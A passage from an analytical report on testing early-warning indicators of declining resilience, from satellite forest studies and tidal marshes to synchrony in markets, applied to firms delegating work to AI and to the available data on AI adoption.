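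Worldwide, abrupt declines tended to follow rising autocorrelation, and the link was stronger for more severe declines. This link came mainly from boreal forests, especially in central Russia and western Canada. Tropical forests showed no significant link, perhaps because fires and droughts strike there without a slow loss of stability beforehand.

The boreal result is the best evidence so far that a trend within a place carries information. However, Forzieri and colleagues filled gaps in the data, such as those caused by snow, with the long-term average for the time of year. Smith and Boers warn that this can bias the indicators if the pattern of gaps changes over the years, which is a concern in boreal forests because they have long snowy seasons. The study also did not measure how fast the forests recovered, so it tests whether rising autocorrelation precedes damage, but not whether it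 reflects slower recovery.

More recently, *Physiological fidelity of a satellite-derived forest resilience indicator in the Amazon* (Song, Knighton and colleagues, 2026) compared autocorrelation with field measurements of trees' hydraulic safety margin in nine forest plots. This margin is how far trees in the dry season are from losing half their capacity to carry water. Plots with a wider margin had lower autocorrelation, and the margin explained up to 57 per cent of the differences between plots.

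Song and colleagues tried seven vegetation indices, three sampling intervals and seven window lengths, and that figure is the best of the 147 combinations. The strongest simple correlation had a p-value of 0.012, and one or two of the 147 would be expected to reach that level even if there were no real relationship. The good results did cluster at two-month intervals and a four-year window. Song and colleagues plausibly suggest that monthly values are too alike and quarterly ones miss the recovery. But the study had nine plots, so the choice of settings needs to be confirmed on other forests. Song and colleagues leave the study of changes within a plot to future work.

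### Snapshot indicators in two tidal marshes

All of these tests used autocorrelation or variance over time. Van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017) compared snapshot indicators with measured recovery in two Dutch marshes in *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*. Seawater covers the lower parts of a marsh for longer, and beyond a certain point plants give way to bare mud. That point was 47 per cent of the time under water in one marsh and 43 per cent in the other.

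Aerial photographs taken over about 25 years showed when plants disappeared from each 25-centimetre cell and when they came back. Recovery slowed steadily with longer flooding in both marshes. The researchers confirmed this by transplanting clumps of cordgrass to six heights, clipping them to the ground and measuring how much grew back. A similar experiment with a different plant in a North American marsh had the same result.

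The snapshot indicators did less well. Spatial variance and neighbour correlation rose sharply near the edge in both marshes, but the trends were significant in only one. They also rose late, changing little until the ground was flooded about 32 per cent of the time. The theory predicts some of this delay. If λ falls linearly to zero, a variance proportional to 1/λ has only doubled by the halfway point. As on the half-cleared seaweed shore, the patchwork of plants and bare ground may also have raised the variance.

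### Ranking, tracking and prediction

The evidence supports ranking, at least for autocorrelation computed over time from microwave data and averaged over many places. There is much less support for snapshot indicators, which gave a significant result in one of two marshes.

Hardly any studies have tested tracking directly, because a test requires at least two disturbances in the same place. The 2022 study had only 918 more disturbances than locations, so at most 9 per cent of its locations had a second one. The researchers considered this too few to measure changes in recovery over time and used the indicators instead. Among places with a significant trend in either indicator, the share losing stability rose from 28 per cent in 1992–2004 to 59 per cent in 2004–2017. This finding again relies on space-for-time substitution, the assumption that a relationship observed between places also holds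 within each place.

None of the satellite studies shows that the indicators can predict a shift to another state. The 2022 study deliberately left out places that never returned to their earlier state, which are the ones that might have tipped. Bathiany, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem Resilience Monitoring and Early Warning Using Earth Observation Data*, distinguish between a system's recovery speed and the size of the shock it can survive. The two often decline together, but recovery can also slow in a system with only one stable state, so they stress that indicators of slowing cannot by themselves show whether another state exists. Forzieri and colleagues estimated that 23 per cent of undisturbed forests had reached a critical level of autocorrelation and were still losing stability, but cautioned that this is not enough for a shift to another state.

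### Running the test on firms

To repeat the test on firms, an analyst would start with a disturbance that has a recorded date and an outside cause, to exclude ordinary bad quarters. An outage at an AI supplier is one candidate, because it affects firms whatever their condition. The minimum drop required to include a firm should be the same number of percentage points for every firm, because a threshold based on each firm's usual fluctuations would exclude more of the firms that recover slowly, which fluctuate more.

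Recovery needs an equally precise definition. If a firm normally resolves 80 per cent of complaints on time, falls to 60 per cent and is back at 70 per cent two quarters later, it has closed half the gap, so its recovery rate is λ = ln(2)/2 ≈ 0.35 per quarter. Before calculating λ, the analyst should subtract any change over the same period in similar firms that the disturbance did not reach. As with greenness, the measure can recover when the ability it is meant to track has not. A firm may resolve complaints on time again because it bought a different AI system, although its staff can no longer do the work. To study the staff's recovery, the analyst has to measure the share of complaints they resolve on time without AI.

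Some firms will not have recovered when the data end, and leaving them out makes recovery look too fast. van Belzen and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that also works for a group of firms:

recovery rate = number of recoveries / total time that all disturbed units spent waiting

Suppose six of ten firms recover after a combined 12 quarters, and the other four have still not recovered after six quarters each. The recovery rate is 6/(12 + 24) = 0.17 per quarter. Leaving out the four unrecovered firms would give 6/12 = 0.5, three times as high. If a second disturbance hits a firm before it has recovered, its waiting time should count only up to that disturbance.

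The analyst computes the indicator only from reports before the disturbance. They choose the window, the outcome and any corrections using one set of firms, then test the indicator once on a held-out set. Firms that share an AI supplier or an industry should go in the same set, because otherwise near-copies of the same case end up in both. The indicator should also predict recovery better than a simple measure such as firm size, both within industries and between them.

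### Eight firms with noisy recoveries

Measurement error can hide a perfect relationship. The table shows eight invented firms whose true recovery rates per quarter range from 0.2 to 0.9. Each measured recovery rate is off by 0.2, too high for half the firms and too low for the other half. The same is true of the rates estimated from autocorrelation. The two sets of errors are unrelated to the true rates and to each other.

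| Firm | True rate | Measured after the disturbance | Estimated from autocorrelation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| F | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| H | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the indicator were exact, its correlation with the measured recovery rates would be 0.75, and the whole shortfall from 1 would come from noise in measuring recovery. With errors in both columns the correlation is 0.57. In general,

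observed correlation = true correlation × √(q₁ × q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of the variance in the two columns that reflect real differences between firms. Here both are 0.57 and the true correlation is 1.

### How many disturbances a test needs

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5 per cent level, the number of independent disturbances must be about

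n = 3 + 7.85/z², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

For the eight firms' correlation of 0.57, that is 22 disturbances. It is 85 for a correlation of 0.3 and 194 for 0.2.

Real quarterly data would be noisier than the table. With eight quarters per firm and a φ near 0.6, the estimate of λ from autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.47. If the drop is five times the firm's usual fluctuation, and the analyst estimates λ from the share of the drop that remains one quarter later, the standard error is about 0.27. If the true rates vary as much as in the table, the observed correlation would be about 0.28 even for a perfect indicator, and the test would require almost 100 disturbed firms. With a true correlation of 0.7, it would require almost 200.

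The requirement of 200 firms also assumes that they are independent. Suppose instead that they come in groups of 20 that share a supplier, and that the indicator and the measured recovery each have a within-group correlation of 0.3. The requirement then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7, to about 540 firms, all of them in the held-out group. A study of a country with 30 regions could detect only an observed correlation of about 0.5 or more.

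The discussion so far applies to ranking. Tracking compares the change in a firm's indicator between two disturbances with the change in its recovery rate, and taking differences doubles the error variance of both measures. If firms' recovery rates typically change by 0.1 per quarter, the observed correlation would be about 0.04, and the test would need more than 5,000 firms with two disturbances each. Testing prediction requires firms that never return to their earlier state. Estimating the share of these firms that the indicator flagged, to within 10 percentage points, could take 96 of them. Estimating the rate of false alarms could take a similar number of firms that did recover.

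## Separating rising synchrony from shared shocks

Firms that share a supplier provide fewer independent cases for a test, and they also tend to rise and fall together. Synchrony is how closely units move together over time. Researchers have proposed rising synchrony as a warning sign, because units that influence one another move more alike as their recovery weakens. But synchrony also rises when the same outside events hit all the units harder, even if every unit is as stable as before.

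### Two measures of synchrony

The simpler measure is the average pairwise correlation. The analyst correlates each unit's record with every other unit's and averages the results over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The other measure comes from principal component analysis, which finds the pattern of joint movement that accounts for the most variance (the first component). Synchrony is then that component's share of the total variance. If all units fluctuate equally and every pair has the correlation ρ,

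share of the first component = [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For 100 units with a ρ of 0.2, the share is 21 per cent.

Moran's I needs only one snapshot, but both of these measures need several dates, and the first component's share is misleading when there are few. Once the analyst has subtracted each unit's average, eight quarterly values contain at most seven components, so the first accounts for at least a seventh of the variance even if the units are unrelated. Slow recovery raises that share further. If a very large number of independent units never recovered, the first component would account for about 63 per cent of the variance over eight quarters, because each record would drift up or down and most of the drifts would resemble the same curve, either upright or inverted. The average pairwise correlation avoids this problem because unrelated units drift in opposite directions as often as in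 the same direction.

Near a tipping point, one pattern of movement slows down much more than the others, so *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* proposes using both the first component's size and its share of the total variance as warnings. Once the slow pattern dominates, any two units that take part in it have a correlation close to 1, or close to −1 if it moves them in opposite directions. In *Spatial correlation as leading indicator of catastrophic shifts*, Dakos, van Nes and colleagues (2009) simulated two harvested patches with different carrying capacities. With little exchange between them, each patch collapsed at its own harvesting rate. With strong exchange, both collapsed at the same harvesting rate, and their biomass became more similar beforehand.

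### The Moran effect

Units that have no contact can also move together. *The Geographic Moran Effect* (Jiao, Yao and Thill, 2026) traces this idea to early studies of lynx populations in Canada. In 1953 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that separate populations become as correlated as the weather they experience.

The simplest case is two unconnected units with the same autocorrelation φ:

x₁(t + 1) = φx₁(t) + e₁(t)

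x₂(t + 1) = φx₂(t) + e₂(t)

The covariance between the units is the covariance of their shocks divided by 1 − φ², and the variance of each unit is the variance of its shocks divided by the same number. Dividing one by the other cancels φ, so

correlation between the units = correlation between their shocks

When unconnected units recover equally fast, their synchrony therefore contains no information about how fast they recover. All of them could be close to tipping without any change in synchrony.

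If only one of the two units slows down, synchrony falls. With autocorrelations φ₁ and φ₂,

correlation between the units = correlation between their shocks × √[(1 − φ₁²)(1 − φ₂²)] / (1 − φ₁φ₂)

Suppose the shocks have a correlation of 0.5 and both units start with a φ of 0.6. If φ rises to 0.9 in one unit, the correlation between the units falls from 0.50 to 0.38, because the effects of past shocks now last longer in that unit than in the other. An analyst who took the falling synchrony as reassuring would miss the danger to that unit.

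### Stronger shared shocks with unchanged recovery

Shared shocks can also raise several warnings at once. Write each unit's fluctuation as

x = f + e

where f is a factor common to all units and e is the unit's own fluctuation, with a variance of 1. The correlation between two units is

correlation = variance of f / (variance of f + 1)

If the standard deviation of f is 0.5, the correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. If it doubles to 1, the correlation is 1/2 = 0.50. The table adds the assumption that f is more persistent than e, with constant lag-one autocorrelations of 0.8 for f and 0.4 for e.

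| Statistic | Standard deviation of f = 0.5 | Standard deviation of f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two units | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| First component's share, 100 units | 21% | 51% |
| Variance of one unit over time | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Autocorrelation of one unit | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Variance across units at one date | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Synchrony, variance over time and autocorrelation all rise, although nothing recovers more slowly. Autocorrelation rises because the shared factor f, which is more persistent, accounts for more of each unit's movement. Variance across units is a useful check to compute alongside synchrony because it stays the same when f moves all units equally. The check is weaker when units respond to f by different amounts, since f then also raises the variance across them.

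Synchrony can also outlast the event that caused it. *Long-range dispersal promotes spatial synchrony but reduces the length and time scales* (2025) describes simulated populations that started synchronized and, near a critical threshold, took far more than 100 time steps to lose that synchrony. Someone who watched only the early stages might have concluded that dispersal was keeping them synchronized.

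### Rainfall and the Amazon

Blaschke, Nian and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data*, measured synchrony in the Amazon rainforest using microwave data from two satellite sensors, one covering 2002–2011 and the other 2012–2020. They divided the data into cells about 25 kilometres wide, removed trends and seasonal cycles, and averaged each cell's correlation with all cells within 100 kilometres over five-year windows. They also computed each cell's variance and autocorrelation.

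All three indicators rose in 30 and 59 per cent of cells in the earlier sensor's two frequency bands (2002–2011), and in 25 and 22 per cent in the later sensor's two bands (2012–2020). Blaschke and colleagues compare these figures with the 12.5 per cent expected if each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. That benchmark is too low, because variance and autocorrelation tend to rise together even by chance. If they always did, the expected figure would be 25 per cent. Both figures for the earlier sensor exceed this, but neither figure for the later sensor does.

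To test whether the weather was responsible, they computed the same three indicators for rainfall in each cell and checked whether they trended in the same direction as the vegetation's. They concluded that changes in rainfall statistics did not explain the vegetation signals. Declining annual rainfall could not always explain them either, though they note that longer dry seasons or a delayed response might still contribute. Comparing only the direction of trends is a crude test, and it does not cover other shared influences, such as heat.

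In the Amazon, rain is both an outside shock and a link between cells. Trees return moisture to the air, and winds carry it west, where it falls again on the forest. Subtracting all of rainfall's effects would therefore remove part of the coupling that is supposed to produce the warning.

### Markets and banks

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (*Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, 2016) analysed three American and two European stock indices before major crashes, with Dow Jones data going back to 1929. Variance rose before the crashes, but autocorrelation showed weak trends or none. Fast fluctuations grew about as much as slow ones, whereas weaker recovery from shocks would mainly enlarge the slow ones. The researchers concluded that the markets had probably not approached a tipping point, and that increasingly strong shocks had pushed them out of a state that was still stable.

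Rising variance was still informative, though not very precise. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, variance rose strongly in 16 periods. Nine were associated with a crisis and seven were false alarms. One of the nine began more than four years before the crash of 2000.

They also took a preliminary look at the 30 companies in the Dow Jones before the 2008 crash. Variance rose in most of them and most pairs became more correlated, but there was no consistent slowing. Stronger shared shocks would produce this combination if they were no more persistent than the companies' own fluctuations. An analyst who had looked only at synchrony and variance might have reported an approaching tipping point.

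Synchrony does not always rise before a market shift. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* studied how closely the spread of information linked European stock markets. Before the market shifted, these links went from strengthening and weakening together over long periods to switching rapidly and out of step. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compared seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets and found that the warning signals differed from one wave to the next.

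Squartini and colleagues' study of Dutch banks shows that the timing of a warning can depend heavily on what the analyst treats as normal. They found a gradual change from 2005 only when they compared the real network with random networks that gave each bank its actual number of lenders and borrowers. When the random networks matched only the number of banks and loans, the change looked abrupt and came in 2008, too late for a warning. Neither the number of banks nor the density of links was unusual in either year.

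So removing expected structure can reveal a signal as well as destroy one. But the Dutch result comes from one country and one crisis, with no crisis-free banking system for comparison.

### Removing shared shocks

If the shared influences are known, the analyst can measure them and subtract their estimated effect on each unit, but an imperfect measure removes only part of that effect. If the measured driver has a correlation of 0.8 with the true factor f, it explains 0.8² = 64 per cent of the factor's variance and leaves 36 per cent unexplained. In the one-factor example, the correlation between units after this subtraction would still rise from 0.08 to 0.26 when f doubled in size. In a short panel, estimating a separate response for each firm also uses up much of the data.

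Unknown influences are harder to remove. Subtracting the average of all units at each date removes a shock that affects them equally. If some units respond more strongly than others, part of the shock remains, and the analyst can remove the first component of what is left. Jiao and colleagues applied this approach to the Republican vote share in 3,099 American counties over five presidential elections. After they subtracted each county's average and each election's average, the first component accounted for 81 per cent of the remaining variance.

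They interpret this component as the uneven local effect of national events, but acknowledge that a common component does not by itself prove an outside cause. Their significance test shuffles the elections separately within each county, which tests whether the counties moved together but not why. Shuffling also destroys persistence within a county, so counties that drift slowly but independently could still pass the test. To support their interpretation, they show that the component follows the national Republican vote, but that vote is the sum of the county votes, so it is not independent evidence of an outside cause.

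Another approach compares a group of units with its surroundings. *SpatioTemporal Causal Network Diagnostics for Geographic Tipping Point Early Warning* demonstrates the need for this with random maps that have no tipping point. Smoothing the maps more and more, as weather that covers wide areas might, raised Moran's I from about zero to 0.95. The proposed remedy is a score for each group of places:

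score = (average fluctuation within the group × average correlation within it) / average correlation with places outside it

The score divides a group's internal correlation by its correlation with its surroundings, so it does not rise if weather raises all correlations together. A group with an internal correlation of 0.5 scores four times as high when its outside correlation is 0.1 as when it is 0.4. In the tests on random maps, the score's false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent, while Moran's I gave false alarms almost everywhere. The score is designed to find a vulnerable part of a larger system. It could miss a loss of stability across the whole system, because the outside correlation would rise too.

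### When the shared movement is the warning

All of these corrections risk removing the warning along with the shared shocks. Masuda proves that the slow pattern near a tipping point may move every unit equally, in which case subtracting the average removes it. In the earlier model of two units that exchange material at a rate D, their average recovers at the rate λ and the difference between them at λ + 2D. If D is 5 and λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the variance of the average grows fivefold, while the variance of the difference grows by only 4 per cent. Subtracting the average would therefore discard almost all of the warning.

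The obvious response is to keep the common movement and test whether it recovers more slowly than before. The table shows what an analyst would see in a panel of many units.

| What changed | Synchrony | Autocorrelation of the average | Autocorrelation of departures from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared shocks became stronger | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shared shocks last longer | Rises | Rises | Unchanged |
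| Recovery weakened, strong exchange | Rises | Rises | Almost unchanged |
| Recovery weakened, no exchange | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |

If the average slows, stronger shocks alone can't be the cause. The cause could still be either longer-lasting shocks or weaker recovery in a tightly connected system, because the rows for those two cases are the same. For example, a three-year recession would make the average of all firms sluggish even if each firm adjusted to its customers as quickly as ever.

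A brief shock with a known date can help distinguish weaker recovery from a longer-lasting shock. After a one-day outage, the affected firms might take longer to catch up with unaffected firms than they did after a similar outage a year earlier. Recovery has then probably weakened, because the shock itself did not last longer.

Using the average also brings back the need for a long time series, which cross-sections were meant to avoid. A thousand firms have only one average at each date, and surveying more firms adds no dates, so detecting a slowdown would again take decades unless the analyst has many separate groups of firms.

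### Shocks that reach many AI users at once

Firms that use AI face several shared shocks, and the best comparison depends on whom each one reaches.

| Shock | Firms it reaches | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Customers who switch to it | Customers who stay on the older model |
| Price change | Firms that pay for each use | Firms with fixed-price contracts |
| Outage | Customers of one supplier | Customers of other suppliers |
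| Regulation | Firms in one country or industry | Similar firms outside its scope |
| Changed survey wording | All respondents, but only on paper | Respondents who still get the old wording |

Suppose synchrony rises from 0.2 to 0.5 among the customers of a supplier that has had several outages, but stays at 0.2 among other firms. The outages are then the more likely explanation. If synchrony rises equally in both groups, the outages alone cannot explain the rise, but a shock that affected all the firms still could.

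These comparisons are imperfect because firms choose their suppliers and contracts. Firms with fixed-price contracts may be larger, and larger firms may have more staff who can take over when the AI fails. An outage may also send customers to competitors that use another supplier. Those supposedly unaffected firms would become busier, and the comparison would exaggerate the damage at the affected firms. The analyst should check that the two groups moved similarly before the event and leave out firms that compete directly with affected ones.

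A new model is harder to treat as a passing disturbance because it may permanently change how much work firms delegate. If it does, firms will move together towards a new usual level, and in a short record that shared trend can look like slow recovery from a shock. If model releases also drive firms towards a tipping point, subtracting their effects would hide the approach to that point. It is better to use release dates to estimate the shift in each firm's usual level, then study how the firm recovers from fluctuations around the new level.

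### Dependence on one supplier

A rise in synchrony can still be harmful when it comes entirely from shared shocks. If 600 of 1,000 firms use the same AI supplier, one failure can disrupt all 600 at once, and customers who would normally go elsewhere may find that most of the alternatives are disrupted too. If the firms were split evenly among six suppliers, one supplier's failure would disrupt about 167.

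This danger exists even if every firm recovers within a day. Measuring it takes only a list of which firms use which supplier, not an early-warning indicator, as long as the list includes indirect dependence, such as software from different vendors that runs on the same AI model. If firms were approaching a tipping point, they would take longer to return to normal after each comparable outage, even once the supplier was back. Eventually some would not return at all, perhaps because the staff who knew the work had left.

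Dependence on a shared supplier can make tipping more likely, because it makes large shocks possible, and a large enough shock can push even a stable system into another state. Using a second supplier protects a firm against an outage at the first, but it doesn't preserve the firm's ability to do the work without AI. Preserving that ability requires people who still practise the work.

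## Choosing data on AI adoption and delegation

No public dataset records whether firms that hand work to AI still have people who practise it. Most available data measure adoption, and even those estimates range from about a fifth of firms to almost nine in ten, depending on whom researchers asked and what they counted as use.

### The Census Bureau's business survey

The largest source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample contains about 1.2 million US employers outside farming, split into six panels of roughly 200,000. The Bureau surveys one panel every two weeks, so it surveys each firm every 12 weeks for a year. It publishes results by sector, by state and for the 25 largest metropolitan areas. Allen (2026) adds in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the Bureau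 draws a new sample each year and that each firm receives four or five questionnaires. Five reports 12 weeks apart, as in the earlier example, are therefore about the most this survey can provide for each firm.

Only about 20,000 firms answer in each two-week round. If 20 per cent of them use AI, the national estimate has a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20,000) = 0.3 percentage points

If the same answers were spread evenly over the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each would have answers from about 390 firms, with a standard error of 2 points. The error would be larger in small states, and weighting the answers increases it further. Averaging the six rounds of a 12-week cycle reduces the standard error for an average state to about 0.8 points.

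Sampling error can also produce a false warning. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of users and n is the number of firms sampled in each state, and it grows as p rises towards one half. With 390 firms per state, an increase in adoption from 10 to 25 per cent raises this variance from 2.3 to 4.8 squared percentage points. The measured variance across states would therefore grow by 2.5 squared percentage points even if the true differences between states did not change. An analyst should subtract the squared standard errors from the measured variance before comparing dates.

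The public figures do not follow individual firms. Successive rounds survey different panels, and even when a panel is surveyed again, the Bureau publishes only group shares. If 20 per cent of firms used AI both times, they could be the same firms, or many could have started while as many stopped. The autocorrelation of yes/no answers depends on that turnover, which only the confidential firm-level answers show.

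### Two changes of question

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that use under this definition rose from 3.7 per cent of firms in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. On 17 November 2025, the Bureau began asking whether a firm had used AI in "any of its business functions", and measured use jumped to about 18 per cent.

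Neither adding a constant to the old figures nor multiplying them by a fixed factor will join the two series. In Allen's figures, reported use rose by 10.6 percentage points (47 per cent) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159 per cent) in manufacturing. The gap between these two sectors widened from about 18 to 21 points, which raises the variance between them by almost 40 per cent. An analyst who missed the change of wording could mistake that increase for a warning.

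The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, because of an executive order. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes the new question, which uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI" with a note in brackets that this used to be called AI. The examples shown to firms also changed, from terms such as "machine learning" and "voice recognition" to uses such as marketing, forecasting and customer service. This may matter more than the new name, since a manager who writes advertisements with a chatbot might not have recognized that as machine learning.

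The staggered panels make it possible to measure the effect of the wording, because the last panel to get the old question and the first to get the new one answered only two weeks apart. If the Bureau assigns firms to panels at random, the difference between their national results has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a wording effect of one point would be detectable. For an average state the standard error is 2.9 points, so the effect would have to be nearly 6 points to be detectable.

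Between December 2025 and May 2026, national AI use stayed between 17 and 20 per cent. By early October 2026, averages over six rounds had reached 41 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 per cent in the size classes below 50 employees. In December, *Fortune* reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census survey. That figure probably reflects the survey's newest wording, which may explain some of the apparent rise since October.

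### What the AI supplement adds

The Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions about AI, in the winters of 2023–24 and 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 firms answered the second time, roughly 10 per cent of those asked. Among firms that used AI, 66 per cent used it only to augment tasks, that is, to help employees with work they still do. Among firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that at 10 per cent of AI-using firms, AI now performs tasks that employees used to do.

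These are the official figures that come closest to measuring delegation, but they describe very few firms. If 18 per cent of firms use AI and a tenth of those have handed tasks over to it, that is 1.8 per cent of all firms, or about 2,100 respondents. Only about 600 of them would have replaced more than a small number of tasks, an average of about 12 per state.

A firm that uses AI to replace a task may still check the output, for example by having a clerk read every invoice the AI writes. The two supplements used separate samples two years apart, so they cannot be used to track changes at any particular firm.

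The supplements also asked whether AI had changed firms' total employment in the past six months. Tabarrok reports that 94.6 per cent of firms in the earlier supplement and 95.7 per cent in the later one said it had not. These answers are evidence about layoffs but not about delegation, because a firm can keep all its staff and still stop reviewing what the AI does.

### Executives, workers and payments

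Other sources give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. Allen compares the Census data with a November 2025 survey of US executives, in which firms that use AI employed 78 per cent of the workforce. In a survey of individuals that same month, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work.

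Allen thinks that differences in the samples probably explain much of the gap with the Census data. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of US firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, so weighting by employment should raise the Census estimate. Weighting the October 2026 figures by each size class's share of employment raises it only from about 23 to 34 per cent, still less than half of 78 per cent. This calculation misses that the very largest firms may use AI more than others in the top class. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from who answers and what they count as use.

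For early warning, a measure that is always too low is less harmful than one whose error changes over time. Allen suggests that the pressure on respondents may have reversed. When chatbots were new and companies worried about security, staff had reasons to hide their use. Now senior leaders may feel pressure to report it. That change would look like growing adoption even if actual use had stayed the same.

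Payment records avoid this problem. Benaich (2026) reports in *AI adoption in 2026* that 55.9 per cent of the US businesses in the transaction data of Ramp, a spending platform, paid for an AI product in September 2026. By comparison, nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide McKinsey survey said their organization regularly uses AI. Ramp's figure misses free tools and AI products that firms buy outside the platform, and a firm may pay for a subscription that nobody uses.

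The records behind that index could still be useful because they cover the same customers every month, and spending can fall and recover gradually. But a price cut would look like businesses cutting back on AI, and the published index gives only the share of businesses that paid for AI at all.

### Anthropic's index of Claude use

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of how people use it. The September 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* covered more than 150 countries and every US state. Anthropic also began to report how businesses use Claude through its API, the interface that lets them build the model into their own software. The index for a place is

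usage index = its share of Claude use / its share of the working-age population

Denmark's index of 2.1 means that its residents use Claude about twice as much as expected for its population. Since the index compares shares, it would stay the same if use doubled everywhere, so it does not capture any change common to all places.

The differences between US states have narrowed. Anthropic (2026), in *Economic primitives*, measured them with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all states use Claude equally. It fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. To estimate how long the narrowing would take, the report fitted

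log(index now) = α + β × log(index three months earlier)

The estimate of β was about 0.77, so a state's distance from the national average would shrink by 23 per cent a quarter and by 90 per cent in a little over two years. But noise exaggerates this speed. A state whose August figure was too high by chance will usually have a lower one in November, even if nothing changed. Using the make-up of each state's workforce as an instrument to remove the noise gave a β of 0.86 to 0.89, which means the distance would take four to five years to shrink by 90 per cent.

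Anthropic estimated that US states would reach equal use in two to five years, but warned that this rested on only three months of change. After another three months, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) revised the estimate to five to nine years. Use did not become more equal between countries, as the 20 with the highest use per person increased their share of the population-adjusted total from 45 to 48 per cent.

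β resembles an autocorrelation but does not measure recovery from a disturbance. The equation assumes that all states are heading for the same level, yet the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the differences between them. If those differences last, the states will never fully converge. Narrowing gaps also reduce the structural spread, which could hide growing fluctuations.

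Anthropic's reports also classify conversations as automated if a person hands over a task with little further discussion, and as augmented if the person works on it with Claude or learns from it. In the consumer product, the automated share rose from 41 per cent in January 2025 to about 49 per cent in August, then fell to 45 per cent in November. In business use through the API, the automated share was about three quarters.

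The automated share could have fallen in November without people taking work back. Anthropic had added features that encourage collaboration and had switched to a newer model to classify the conversations, though it expects such switches to have modest effects. Programming work was also moving from the consumer product to the API. If 45 of 100 conversations are automated and 20 of those 45 move to another product, the automated share of the remaining 80 falls to 31 per cent, even though people delegate as much as before.

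Timing affected the samples too. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of consumer conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday during the February sample week. In a later edition, Anthropic replaced these seven-day samples with continuous sampling and monthly figures. The change will help future analysts but adds another break to a short series.

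A single supplier's data also cover only its own customers. If a firm moves from Claude to a competitor's model, Anthropic's data show a decline in use, just as they would if the firm had returned the work to its staff.

### The panels compared

The standard errors in the table assume that 20 per cent of firms use AI and ignore weighting.

| Data | Unit | Frequency and length | Access | Error | What they measure |
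|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Firm | Rounds every two weeks since September 2023; each firm four or five times | Public by sector, size, state and large metropolitan area; firm answers confidential | 0.3 points nationally, about 2 in an average state; two changes of wording | Any use in the past two weeks |
| Census AI supplement | Firm | Two rounds, two years apart | Public group figures; firm answers confidential | Very few firms that have replaced tasks | Business functions; tasks augmented or replaced |
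| Four-country executive survey | Firm | Published in early 2026 | Published tables | Executives may overstate use | Use, and its effects on jobs and output |
| Ramp payments | US customer of Ramp | Monthly | Public index | Misses free tools and other payment methods | Any payment for AI |
| Economic Index | Country or US state | Weeks in August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026; continuous from spring 2026 | Public group figures | Noisy where use is low; one supplier | Relative use; automated or augmented |

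The confidential Census answers and Ramp's underlying records are the most promising data for estimating how fast firms recover, because both follow the same firms over time. The Census figures by state are better than the Economic Index for comparing regions, since they measure a level instead of a share and do not depend on one supplier. However, the Census and Ramp data all measure adoption rather than delegation.

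### Why adoption is a poor stand-in for delegation

If firms are of similar size, the share of all their tasks that AI does unchecked is

delegated share = (share of firms that use AI) × (share of their tasks that AI does) × (share of those tasks that nobody reviews)

Suppose a quarter of firms use AI, it does 10 per cent of their tasks, and 30 per cent of those tasks go unreviewed. The delegated share is then 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.75 per cent. If AI comes to do 20 per cent of these firms' tasks and the unreviewed part rises to 60 per cent, the delegated share quadruples to 3 per cent, while adoption stays at a quarter.

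Adoption can also rise substantially without much delegation. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but executives' use averaged only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

Anthropic is at the opposite extreme. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half of their working week, so employees have built tools to monitor the agents. A yes/no survey on AI use would record Anthropic the same way as a shop that used a chatbot once in the past two weeks.

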